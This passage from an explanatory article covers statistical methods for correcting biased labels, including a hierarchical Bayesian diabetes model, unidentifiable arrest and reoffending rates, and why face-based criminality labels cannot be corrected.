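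The hierarchical Bayesian approach makes this kind of adjustment for individuals, using separate layers for the hidden illness and the recorded diagnosis. Each person has an unobserved severity, which depends on their features. They have diabetes if their severity passes one threshold, and a diagnosis if it passes a higher one. The diagnosis threshold is higher still for people without insurance. The diagnoses show how severity varies with the features but not how far apart the thresholds are, so the researchers set those distances from the published figures.

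In a Bayesian method, researchers express what they already believe about an unknown quantity as a range of more and less likely values, called a prior. The data then narrow that range where they can. Where the data contain no information about the quantity, the answer depends entirely on the prior.

The researchers tested the approach on a national health survey that included blood tests. Its predictions of diabetes risk had a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.014 for ordinary regression trained on the diagnoses. A regression trained on true diabetes status had an error of 0.011, so the correction did about as well as training on the correct labels.

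This result depends on the 29 and 16 per cent figures. If they came from another country or period, the model would correct by the wrong amount. When researchers are unsure of such a figure, they can repeat the analysis with several plausible values to see how much the predictions change, though this doesn't show which value is right.

### Why the training data aren't enough

All of these methods need outside information because different combinations of true outcomes and labelling errors can produce the same labels. Police in area A rearrested 18 per cent of the people with criminal records. That would happen if 18 per cent reoffended and police caught all of them, if 30 per cent reoffended and police caught 60 per cent of them, or if 90 per cent reoffended and police caught 20 per cent of them.

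Modelling the errors in more detail doesn't avoid this problem. The paper on hierarchical models also analyses Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulation of policing and arrests. Let α be the direct effect of policing on arrests, β the link between policing and behaviour, and γ the effect of behaviour on arrests. The average level of arrests in each neighbourhood depends only on α + βγ. This sum is 0.40 when α is 0.40 and β is 0, and also when α is 0.32, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.4. The arrest averages are therefore identical in the two cases, even though people in heavily policed neighbourhoods behave differently only in the second.

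The model removed the bias between neighbourhoods when the researchers gave it the right values. With the wrong β, its errors again varied with the level of policing. A blood test could show which values were right if the label were diabetes, but the researchers call the true crime rate "empirically inaccessible". Surveys of victims and offenders give partial evidence of it.

Adriaensen and colleagues warn that estimating the error rates while training the classifier can leave several classifiers, some of them biased, that fit the recorded labels equally well. They instead take the rates from prior knowledge of the subject or from a small set of examples with both biased and unbiased labels.

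None of these methods can help if nobody can say what the target is. To correct Wu and Zhang's labels with a trusted sample, experts would first have to decide which of Bowyer and colleagues' five photographs of the same person show a criminal. Combining several labels wouldn't solve this problem. If three language models had learned the same stereotype of what a criminal looks like, their labels would agree more often than chance. The calculation could then produce an estimate of the true share of criminals and of each model's error rates, but the hidden category it had found would be faces that fit the stereotype.
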